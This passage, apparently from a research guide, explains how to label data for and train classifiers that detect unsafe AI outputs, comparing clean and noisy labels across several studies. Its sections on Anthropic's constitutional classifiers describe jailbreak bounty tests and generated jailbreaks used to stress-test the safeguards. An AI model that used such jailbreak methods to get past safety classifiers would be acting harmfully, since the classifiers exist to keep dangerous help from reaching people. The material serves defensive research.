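This method still needs clean labels, but they can come from a related task that has plenty of them. The method worked less well when the new task had a different format. Selection can also remove difficult items, and *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that this can weaken a student on hard questions. In the chemistry example, the difficult items would include answers that are almost detailed enough to be dangerous.

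AI systems have recently found much better methods, but these may not transfer to other models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for new methods for five days, and their best recovered 97%. There was no limit on how often the agents could have their predictions scored, so clean labels guided the search even though the student didn't train on them. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' methods on a much larger production model, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

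### Getting more from the clean labels

Mallen and Belrose placed two labelled examples before every item in training and testing. This few-shot prompt, which helps the model recognise the task, raised accuracy from 70% to 75% with a budget of 65 units and from 82% to 84% with 1,025 units, but did not change the best result with 257. Both examples had noisy labels, and using clean labels instead made little difference.

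The prompt also reduced the advantage of buying noisy labels. With 257 clean labels and no noisy training set, accuracy averaged 73% when the prompt included the two examples and at most 63% when it didn't. The best mixture of clean and noisy labels still scored 77%, but the clean-only results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance. A developer should therefore try a better prompt before paying for a noisy corpus.

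In uncertainty sampling, the developer runs the model on unlabelled items after the noisy stage and sends the expert those with scores closest to 0.5. An expert's label is more informative on these items than on one the model already classifies correctly with a score of 0.99. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at 257 units and made no difference at the larger budgets. It slows the project because the expert can't start labelling these items until the noisy stage is finished.

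Uncertainty sampling can miss systematic mistakes in the noisy labels. If the classifier has learned from those labels that refusals are unsafe, it may score refusals at 0.95, and the chemist will never see one. The chemist should therefore also label some items chosen at random, or from kinds of answer that the developer suspects are mislabelled.

Larger models needed fewer clean labels when Mallen and Belrose tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with noisy labels that were 70.2% accurate. Fine-tuning on 256 or even 1,024 clean labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge, but it brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 clean labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. It had also had extra training in answering questions, so its size may not be the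 main reason. Current models are much more capable, so the quality-dominant regime probably starts at smaller budgets for tasks already within their capabilities.

### Applying the result to the chemistry classifier

The developer's $5,000 would buy 600 labels from the chemist, which puts it between the second and third budgets in the table. The experiment therefore suggests spending most of the money on the chemist and some on crowd workers. For example, $500 would buy 6,250 crowd labels and leave enough for 540 from the chemist.

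Whether this is worthwhile depends on how accurate the crowd workers are. If their labels keep only 4% of the signal, as the majority votes in *MetaHarm* did, then by the inverse-square rule 6,250 of them are worth about 10 clean labels, and the developer would have given up 60 clean labels to get them. The chemist should check a small batch of crowd labels before the developer orders the rest.

The experiment also differs from this task. Its test sets and training pools had equal numbers of each class. A balanced sample of 135 clean labels includes about 67 positive examples, but if 4% of answers are unsafe, a random sample of that size includes about five. The tasks also resembled text the models had seen in pretraining, and none tested whether a classifier can be more than 99% accurate.

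The noisy labels were also better than their price suggests, because the teacher was trained on 8,000 correct labels per task. Mallen and Belrose didn't count those labels, which at 1 unit each would cost about twice the largest budget in the table. A developer who had 8,000 clean labels could simply train on them. The experiment is a better guide when the noisy labels come from a source that already exists, such as crowd workers or a general-purpose language model. Even then, the table gives the best mixture only in hindsight, and a developer would have to estimate it in advance.

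### One label per item or several?

Suppose crowd workers are right 80% of the time and their errors are random and independent. The majority of three workers is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6%. A developer who can afford 3,000 labels can therefore have 3,000 items with 80% of labels correct or 1,000 items with 89.6% correct. A cheaper way to get the same majority is to ask a third worker only when the first two disagree, which takes an average of 2.32 labels per item. By the (1 − 2*e*)² rule, these options are worth:

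| How the developer spends 3,000 labels | Items | Correct labels | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 3,000 | 80% | 1,080 |
| Third label only after a disagreement | 1,293 | 89.6% | 811 |
| Three labels per item | 1,000 | 89.6% | 627 |

For training, single labels are worth 72% more than three per item. The advantage holds at any accuracy above chance. If a single label keeps a share *c* = 1 − 2*e* of the signal, a majority of three keeps (3*c* − *c*³)/2, so the ratio between the two options is

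3*c*² / ((3*c* − *c*³)/2)² = 12 / (3 − *c*²)²

This rises from 1.33 for workers who are barely better than guessing to 3 for nearly perfect ones.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes, from theory and experiments, that labelling many items once is better when items are cheap, labels are expensive and the workers are good enough. In the example above, three labels per item would be better only if obtaining an item cost more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. A language model can produce answers for far less than that, but if unsafe answers are rare, it can make sense to label the few available ones several times.

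A majority vote also discards information, because a vote of two to one counts the same as a unanimous one. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) tested marking objects in images on a limited budget and found that repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods that account for the different annotators. Developers can also vary the number of labels per item. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) describes a method that estimates whether another label for an already labelled item would be more informative than a first label for a new one. Classifiers trained with this method needed far fewer labels than those trained with other selection methods.

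Labelling each item more than once is more useful for a test set than for a training set. During training, random errors on different items largely cancel out, but in a test they change the reported result. If a fifth of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier appears to have an error rate of 20%, however many items the test contains. With three labels per item, the apparent error rate falls to 10.4%. Single labels are still more efficient for finding out which of two classifiers is better, for the same reason that random errors do not mislead early stopping. But a developer deciding whether a classifier is good enough to use needs to know its actual error rate, so accurate labels are worth paying for even if they make the test set smaller.

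All these calculations assume independent errors, so they don't apply to mistakes that most of the workers share.

### Annotators of unequal skill

Majority votes work badly when many of the annotators are unreliable. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, present a training method that estimates each annotator's reliability without any clean labels. It treats each label as a mixture of the classifier's own prediction and a random guess. With *K* possible labels, the probability that annotator *i* gives label *y* is

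β*ᵢ* × (classifier's probability for *y*) + (1 − β*ᵢ*) / *K*

Training adjusts the classifier and the annotators' reliability scores βᵢ together. Annotators get high scores if their labels often fit the pattern the classifier has learned from everyone's labels, and low scores if their labels look random.

Suppose the classifier gives an answer a 5% chance of being unsafe, and an annotator labels it "unsafe". If β is 0.9, the formula gives that label a probability of 0.095, and the penalty is −ln 0.095, or about 2.4, which pushes the classifier's estimate up. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.455 and the penalty is about 0.8, so the label has much less influence.

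Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or as toxic, neutral or healthy. For each task, they selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. They compared REALM with ordinary fine-tuning, majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates before training, using agreements between annotators.

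| Labels and training method | Personal attacks, accuracy | Toxicity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label per comment, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.7% | 63.7% |
| One label per comment, REALM | 92.4% | 67.8% |
| All labels, ordinary fine-tuning | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| All labels, majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% |
| All labels, Dawid–Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% |
| All labels, REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% |

On toxicity, training on the majority vote was worse than training on all the conflicting labels. On personal attacks, REALM did better with one label per comment than Dawid–Skene did with all of them, so knowing who gave each label helped more than having extra labels. Developers can record this with almost no effort.

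Selecting the best and worst workers made the differences in skill unusually large. On an emotion dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference. Its reliability estimates can also be poor when there are only two possible labels, as in a safe-or-unsafe task. In one such simulation, an annotator who was right 90% of the time received a score of only 0.28. REALM gives each annotator a single score for all items, so it cannot represent a crowd worker who judges threats well and chemistry badly.

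## What has been found for classifiers of unsafe content?

Few experiments on unsafe content compare a large noisy training set with a small clean one, and most of those also vary something else. In the most direct comparison, from Google, models trained on a few hundred expert labels detected unsafe advertisements at least as well as models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels. Google also chose the experts' examples far more carefully than the crowd's, which may explain much of the result.

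### Google's comparison of crowd and expert labels

Google checks advertisements against safety policies, for instance to catch clickbait. The policies change and new kinds of unsafe ads appear, so Google sometimes has to retrain a classifier on entirely new data. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method that needs few labels.

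The process starts with a language model that has had no training for the task. Given a description of clickbait, it labels a large number of ads. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, and the model misses many of them. A program then groups similar ads, with separate groups for those labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign". Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the model probably can't distinguish the two reliably, so the program picks out pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritises those that cover more of the range of ads.

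The program randomly splits the experts' labels into a training set and a test set. The fine-tuned model then labels the ads again, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts matches their agreement with each other or stops rising.

Krause and Chang tried this on two tasks of different difficulty, using two small Google Gemini models. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, around 95% of them "benign". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa because even policy experts disagree about ambiguous ads.

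| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled training examples | about 400 | about 250 |
| Agreement between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers' agreement with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

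Expert labels greatly improved the larger model. They barely improved the smaller one, but they let it reach the same score with far fewer labels. One possible reason for the small improvement is that the smaller model could not represent the distinctions the experts drew. Krause and Chang report even larger reductions for the bigger models that Google uses in production, which needed up to 10,000 times less data for the same or better quality.

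All the models stopped improving while they still agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. Even the best models agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd workers did. The larger model trained on crowd labels did much worse than the crowd workers, so errors in the labels were probably not its only problem.

### Better labels or better-chosen examples?

Random labelling errors are too weak to explain Google's result. If the classes are balanced and a fraction *e* of the labels is flipped at random, kappa equals 1 − 2*e*, which is the share of the signal that remains. By the inverse-square rule, 100,000 labels would then be as useful as about 35,000 clean ones at a kappa of 0.59, or about 17,000 at a kappa of 0.41. These estimates are too high because the crowd set was far from balanced, but they are still far above the 400 expert labels. Either the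 crowd workers made systematic mistakes, or the expert set had other advantages.

The expert-labelled set had at least three advantages over the crowd-labelled set. Its ads were near the boundary between clickbait and benign, where labels are most useful for training. About 40% of them were positive, compared with 5% of the crowd set. The test ads also came from the same selection process as the expert set, so only the expert-trained model had been trained on the kind of ad used in the test.

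The difference in balance could lower the crowd-trained model's score even if it ranked the ads well. Suppose the share of positives were the only difference between its training set and the test set. The odds that an ad is positive would then be higher in the test set by a factor of

(0.4 / 0.6) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 12.7

An ad that the model scored at 0.073 would have an even chance of being positive, but a threshold of 0.5 would leave it unflagged. Moving the threshold alone might therefore close part of the gap, as it might have done for the chest X-rays that Zhu, Zhang and Ren studied.

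The choice of ads also affects the crowd workers' scores. Krause and Chang measured the scores of 0.59 and 0.41 on the selected ads, which are unusually confusing. The crowd workers probably made fewer mistakes on ordinary ads, most of which are plainly benign.

Google could isolate the effect of label quality by training the model twice on the same few hundred ads, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd workers'. It already has both sets of labels, because it compared them to calculate kappa. Experts could also label a few hundred ads picked at random from each class, to measure the value of the selection method. A third version could keep the 5,000 or so positives in the crowd set and discard benign ads until 40% of the set was positive, leaving about 12,500 labels. All these models would need testing on ordinary ads as well as confusing ones.

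The test sets were small, with about 250 ads for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. A kappa of 0.38 on 150 ads has a standard error of about 0.08, so the improvement on the harder task is much less certain than the improvement on the easier one.

Krause and Chang add that, in their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only if pairs of experts agree at a kappa above 0.8. That can't be a sharp cutoff, because the experts' kappa on the harder task was only 0.78 and their labels still helped the larger model. But agreement on many safety tasks is well below 0.8. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues barely agreed about answers on suicide. When Jo and Wojcieszak had several trained annotators label the same videos, they agreed 87% of the time on addictive content, such as gambling, but only 59% on hate and harassment. When experts agree so little, a developer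 may need to write a more precise rule before paying for more of their time.

### OpenAI's moderation classifier in 2022

OpenAI had met several of the same problems three years earlier, when it built a classifier to moderate users' prompts and its models' outputs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the classifier to recognise sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment, with separate categories for the most severe sexual, hateful and violent content.

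They began with public data because they had no labels of their own. This worked poorly on OpenAI's real traffic, as the first rows of the table show. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are close to average precision. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the base rate.

| Training data | Sexual | Hateful | Violent | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.698 | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
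| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.726 | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
| All of these, plus 60,000 examples from OpenAI's traffic | 0.943 | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

The public data had problems besides wrong labels, and OpenAI's own annotators had labelled some of it. Public datasets mostly contained short texts from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, while the prompts people sent to OpenAI were much longer. The datasets' categories also differed from OpenAI's. Markov and colleagues concluded that public data helps build a first classifier but can make a later one worse once enough properly labelled examples from real traffic are available.

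They tried to reduce the gap between public data and real traffic with domain-adversarial training, which pushes the classifier towards features that look the same in both. With public data alone, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training set included labelled traffic, it raised that score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the score for hateful content fell slightly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues similarly found, when they re-tested text tasks, that sophisticated methods had less of an advantage as good labels accumulated.

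The classifier also learned shortcuts from some public sources. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. It also flagged the phrase "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. These shortcuts are smaller versions of the problem with Reuters' house style. The team found them by deleting words until the score dropped and by having people look for failures.

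OpenAI used its first classifier mainly to find better examples to label. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so annotators labelling at random would have spent nearly all their time on prompts that didn't. OpenAI instead gave them a mixture of random items, items that the current classifier scored highly, and items for which its predictions were uncertain (the uncertainty sampling of the previous section). Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with random sampling over three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 items and the annotators labelled about 2,000 of them.

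| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

At these rates, 2,000 randomly sampled examples would include about two of self-harm, while 2,000 selected by active learning would include 37. The classifier also improved faster in every category with active learning. Because OpenAI gained a great deal from selection when the same annotators labelled both sets, this supports the suspicion that Google's method of choosing ads accounts for part of its result.

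Markov and colleagues found that adding a large noisy set made their classifier worse. They generated synthetic texts, gave each the label specified in its prompt, and mixed them into a labelled set half as large. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but Markov and colleagues suspect this is because most of those studies had only a handful of clean labels. Their own classifier probably had enough clean labels to be past its crossover point.

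Their labels were not perfectly clean either. Nearly every item is safe, so overall agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor check on the labels. The researchers therefore audited ten items in each category that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier rated as likely violations. They also trained classifiers on each half of the data and used them to flag doubtful labels in the other half. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of the flagged labels were wrong, annotators redid all the flagged labels.

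### Clean and noisy labels for detecting hallucinations

Ads and user prompts are easier to collect than examples of a model misbehaving, and experiments on model outputs are more recent than those on ads and prompts. One of the few that directly compares clean and noisy labels is about hallucinations, which are claims a model makes that its source documents contradict or do not support. Hallucinations are not necessarily unsafe, but they are hard to label for reasons similar to those for unsafe outputs. The annotator has to read a long text closely, and the error may be a single sentence.

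*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIVIA+, a dataset built from 3,224 answers by three language models. Eighteen people labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, each was right about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence and used the majority label.

They then made four noisy versions of these labels. One used a language model's judgements of the answers. Two used real annotators' mistakes, one by adopting every dissenting label from chosen annotators and the other by adopting individual dissenting labels at random. The fourth flipped labels at random. Chen and colleagues put the noise at 15% in each version, although they also report that the language model was right on only 74.9% of answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each version and tested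 it on clean labels.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Language model's judgements | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Chosen annotators' dissenting labels | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Individual dissenting labels | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

The noise did little harm. By the inverse-square rule, randomly flipping 15% of labels should do about as much damage as discarding half of a clean training set, so a loss of two or three points in F1 is plausible. Chen and colleagues state in their introduction that errors that depend on content do significant harm, unlike random ones. Their results don't support this, because random flips gave the lowest F1, and they later acknowledge finding no significant difference. One reason may be that annotators disagree mostly about borderline answers, which a classifier would often get wrong anyway.

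The choice of model mattered more than clean labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from 2024, scored 0.694 with a carefully written prompt and no training, which was higher than Mistral-7B scored after training on any of the sets. The length of the source documents also mattered. The fine-tuned classifier's F1 was 0.725 for documents under 1,000 characters and 0.504 for those over 5,000.

Noise in the test labels was more damaging. One detector, Claude with three example answers in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.692 on clean test labels but 0.929 on labels from the language-model judge, because the detector and the judge made many of the same mistakes. Randomly flipping the test labels lowered its F1 to 0.613. A developer who used a language model to label both the training and test sets could therefore mistake a mediocre detector for a very good one.

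Chen and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on HaluEval, an older dataset in which a language model had written wrong answers on request. The F1 was 0.996, compared with 0.663 on TRIVIA+ and 0.671 on another set of naturally occurring errors. Deliberate hallucinations are apparently easy to recognise, so unsafe outputs collected by telling a model to misbehave may also be easier to detect than those that occur naturally.

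### How many labels does a safety classifier need?

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) measured how well a classifier performs when it is trained on a few labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled text. They trained DeBERTa, a model with 180 million parameters, on WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts and responses labelled harmful or harmless. They kept 200 or 2,000 of the labels, half from each class, and hid the rest.

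Semi-supervised learning uses the classifier's own predictions as extra labels. FixMatch, the simplest method Dinută and colleagues tried, makes two copies of each unlabelled text, one lightly changed and one heavily changed. If the classifier is confident about the lightly changed copy, its prediction becomes the training label for the heavily changed one. The two other methods add filters, such as dropping texts whose predictions have kept changing during training. Dinută and colleagues altered the texts by translating them into another language and back, or by having a language model replace the harmful phrases with others of the same meaning.

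| Training data | Prompts, F1 | Responses, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels | 0.748 | 0.586 |
| 200 labels and unlabelled text, best method | 0.795 | 0.611 |
| 2,000 labels | 0.828 | 0.689 |
| 2,000 labels and unlabelled text, best method | 0.856 | 0.709 |
| All labels (77,013 prompts or 34,038 responses) | 0.870 | 0.721 |

For responses, using 17 times as many labels raised F1 by only three points, from 0.689 to 0.721. Unlabelled text provided up to two of those points, but that figure is for the best of six combinations of method and alteration, and picking the best after the fact overstates the gain. The gains did not carry over reliably to other datasets. With 2,000 labels, all six combinations scored three to eight points below ordinary training when tested on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. On responses from XSTest, a set designed to test whether chatbots refuse harmless requests,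 only one of the six did better than ordinary training.

The plateau at 2,000 labels has more than one possible cause, so it doesn't establish that 2,000 labels are enough. A model this small may be unable to learn much more from extra labels. Systematic errors in the training labels would also stop the score from rising, and most of WildGuardMix's training data came from GPT models. The experiment varied the number of labels but not their quality, so it doesn't show whether 2,000 carefully made labels would have beaten all 34,038. Responses were harder to classify than prompts at every training set size, which fits the earlier finding that topics are easier to learn than the difference between safe and unsafe answers.

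### Labels for specialised subjects

General safety classifiers can miss harm that only a specialist would notice. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and someone asking how to hide one may be seeking help with fraud. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for finance, medicine and law without having specialists label the training data. They collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless requests about them, and used other models to generate the answers.

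Three language models from different companies then sorted each item into one of 13 categories of harm or marked it harmless. Choi and colleagues kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category. This removed 4.8% of the specialised items. The final training set had 56,653 items. Of these, 19,907 were specialised, and the rest came from existing datasets and real conversations.

Their classifier had an F1 of 92.7% for responses on a test set of 2,275 specialised items. The next best classifier scored 87.2%, and WildGuard, a leading general classifier, scored 77.4%. OpenAI's older moderation service and Google's Perspective API both scored below 1%.

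Specialists checked only the financial part of the test set. Several of the authors, who work in banking, reviewed the language models' labels and agreed with them at a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers saw and corrected the models' labels instead of labelling the examples independently. Nobody with medical or legal training checked the other parts, although they make up more than half of the test set.

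The specialised training data helped the classifier much more with prompts than with responses. Without it, F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% for prompts, but only from 92.7% to 92.0% for responses. The classifier evidently learned to judge responses from the general data.

The way Choi and colleagues built the dataset may explain this. They had one model comply with harmful requests and another refuse them, and they discarded any item whose final label contradicted its intended one. This would have removed any vague or harmless answers from the first model, which are the kind that a topic label gets wrong and that the chemist would be most useful for judging. Telling compliance from refusal requires much less expertise than deciding whether an answer would work.

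### How many safety labels are wrong?

Developers who reuse public safety datasets also reuse their labelling mistakes. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong labels in 11 datasets of online comments and chatbot conversations. Their program, like Relabeler, compares each text's label with those of the most similar texts. It estimates the flip probabilities from how often similar texts have different labels, then marks the least plausible labels as errors.

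On average, the program marked 6.16% of labels as wrong. The rate was between 2% and 7% in nine of the datasets, including 6.96% in BeaverTails. In one of the BeaverTails errors, someone asks how to hack Amazon to get free books, the chatbot replies that this can't be done legally, and the label is "unsafe".

The two highest error rates, 15.11% and 12.36%, were in two datasets of conversations collected by Anthropic, and the auditors, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, caused many of these errors themselves. The first dataset contained pairs of conversations, marked to show which was less harmful. The auditors split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful", even if both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the error rate was 5.4%. In the second dataset, they gave each exchange the label of its whole conversation. Without these two datasets,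 the average error rate is about 4.5%.

The program's results are themselves noisy labels, and people checked only a small sample of them. The program also misses any mistake that similar texts share. The true error rates could therefore be higher or lower.

Most of the apparent gain in BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails after label correction came from cleaner test labels. Accuracy rose from 88.4% to 92.1% when both the training and test labels were corrected, but only from 91.6% to 92.1% on test items where the original and corrected labels agreed.

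Correcting the training labels helped more with rare kinds of harm. On test items where the program and the original annotators agreed on the label, F1 rose from 37.6% to 51.0% for threats and from 8.3% to 26.5% for severe toxicity. Leaving out the items on which they disagreed may slightly favour the corrected model. The pattern still makes sense, because a few hundred wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones in a rare class but hardly affect a common one.

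Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a more recent relabelling that changed far more labels. They gathered public and private datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection, and found that many labels depended on keywords instead of meaning. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel every item, with an explanation for each decision. The new labels differed from 20.9% of the original labels on 48,218 texts and 20.3% of those on 17,004 images.

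Gemini changed the labels of 9,738 texts from "unsafe" to "safe" and of only 341 from "safe" to "unsafe". Judging by the final class counts, it overturned about a third of the original "unsafe" labels and 2% of the "safe" ones. Avinash and colleagues checked samples of its decisions but report no error rate, so the 20.9% is the share of labels Gemini disagreed with, which may differ from the share that were wrong.

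If most of the changes were right, the original labels had a large systematic error, and a classifier trained on them would learn to flag alarming words.

### Expert grades for harmful advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has trained a classifier on several thousand expert judgements of model outputs. It built the classifier to stop harmful advice from reaching participants in an experiment, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o about their health, careers or relationships. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

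Clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors wrote scoring guides and graded about 6,700 answers from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). Two experts graded each answer, and a third decided if their grades differed by more than one point. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The fine-tuned model classified answers as harmful or safe with 96% accuracy, compared with 77% for the same model without fine-tuning and 93% for GPT-4o with only a prompt. Versions with three billion and 70 billion parameters reached 96% and 97%.

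The experts agreed poorly with one another, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the subject. Their labels may still be worth paying for, although Krause and Chang's rule of thumb implies otherwise, because two experts can disagree about the exact grade on a five-point scale and still agree that an answer is harmful. Luettgau and colleagues also removed the least consistent graders and the most disputed answers, which left 6,274 answers.

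This cleaning also made the classifier's task easier. The two-way test compared grades 0 and 1 with grades 3 and 4 and left out the answers in between. When the model had to predict the exact grade, it was right 70% of the time. The 96% therefore applies to clear cases, but a deployed classifier also has to handle answers that experts disagree about.

During the experiment, the classifier checked every message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o generated a replacement for each one that was flagged. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

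Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest GPT-4o as an obvious source of cheap labels, although the team did not train a classifier on cheap labels for comparison. GPT-4o disagreed with the experts on 7% of the clear cases. If its errors were random, about 1.35 of its labels would be worth one expert label, at a tiny fraction of the price. It is unknown whether the errors were random, and the data no longer included the disputed answers, on which a cheap labeller would probably do worst.

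## Can generated examples or a written policy replace collected labels?

A developer can also ask a language model to write the training examples. If the developer requests an answer that gives practical help with making a poison, the request supplies the label "unsafe", and nobody has to find such an answer in real traffic. Anthropic has used mostly examples made this way to train classifiers that guard its models. OpenAI has released a model that reads a written rule, so it needs no examples of a new one. Both approaches greatly reduce the number of labels people have to collect, but generated examples can still be mislabelled, and people still have to write the rules and check the results.

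### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, the restricted list covers obtaining, making and delivering the most dangerous chemicals. The much longer permitted list includes school chemistry, soap and fireworks. It also includes requests that are harmful for unrelated reasons, such as how to make counterfeit money, presumably so that the classifier learns this particular rule and not a general idea of wrongdoing.

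A language model then wrote prompts on all these subjects, with harmful and harmless answers. It was a "helpful-only" model, which has not had the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and a second model removed any refusals it still produced. To make the data more varied, the researchers had the texts translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new jailbreaks. They also added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

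One fine-tuned language model classifies prompts, and another classifies answers. The second gives a score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none got the model to answer all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

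The researchers then expanded the permitted list, varied the data more and adjusted the thresholds. The new classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 4.4% success rate may be slightly too low, because the jailbreaks all targeted the same ten questions and the researchers had chosen the thresholds partly to maximise detection of jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the work, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public test.

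Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of the generated data and found that those trained on more data were substantially more robust. Their results show that generated examples can be good enough for a working safeguard. However, they did not train a classifier on collected labels for comparison, so their results don't show whether the same effort spent on collected labels would have produced a better safeguard.

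### A cheaper successor

The first system classified prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was recognisably harmful only alongside its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save compute, it added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations.

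The table compares the four tested systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
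| Two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system takes about one-fortieth as much compute to run as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this is roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

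The evidence that the probe also made the system safer is weaker. The 198,000 attempts turned up one serious vulnerability, but the two-stage system without a probe would average 1.7 over the same number of attempts at its measured rate, so this is not clearly an improvement. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks gives better evidence. Combining the probe with a fine-tuned classifier stopped more of these attacks than either did alone, because the two made different mistakes.

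### When a generated example misses its class

The label on a generated example describes what the developer asked for, which may not be what the model wrote. A model asked for a harmful answer may refuse, change the subject or write something too vague to help anyone. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) therefore recommends treating all such labels as weak until someone has cleaned the data.

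These errors are systematic, so even a few can badly mislead the classifier. Suppose a developer requests 10,000 harmful answers and 10,000 harmless ones. The model refuses 500 of the harmful requests, and the harmless set contains 100 refusals. Only 2.5% of labels are wrong, but 83% of the refusals are labelled "harmful", so the classifier will learn to flag refusals. If a filter removes 95% of the refusals from the harmful set, 25 remain there. Only 20% of the remaining refusals are then mislabelled, and the classifier can learn from the correctly labelled majority. The developer should leave the refusals in the harmless set, because the classifier needs correctly labelled examples of them.

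Sharma and colleagues found that leftover refusals, off-topic answers and poor examples of jailbreaks could all make the classifier worse. They recommend checking that each generated jailbreak gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model, and that "harmless" queries are not borderline. This advice comes from their experience, and they had not tested all of it in controlled experiments.

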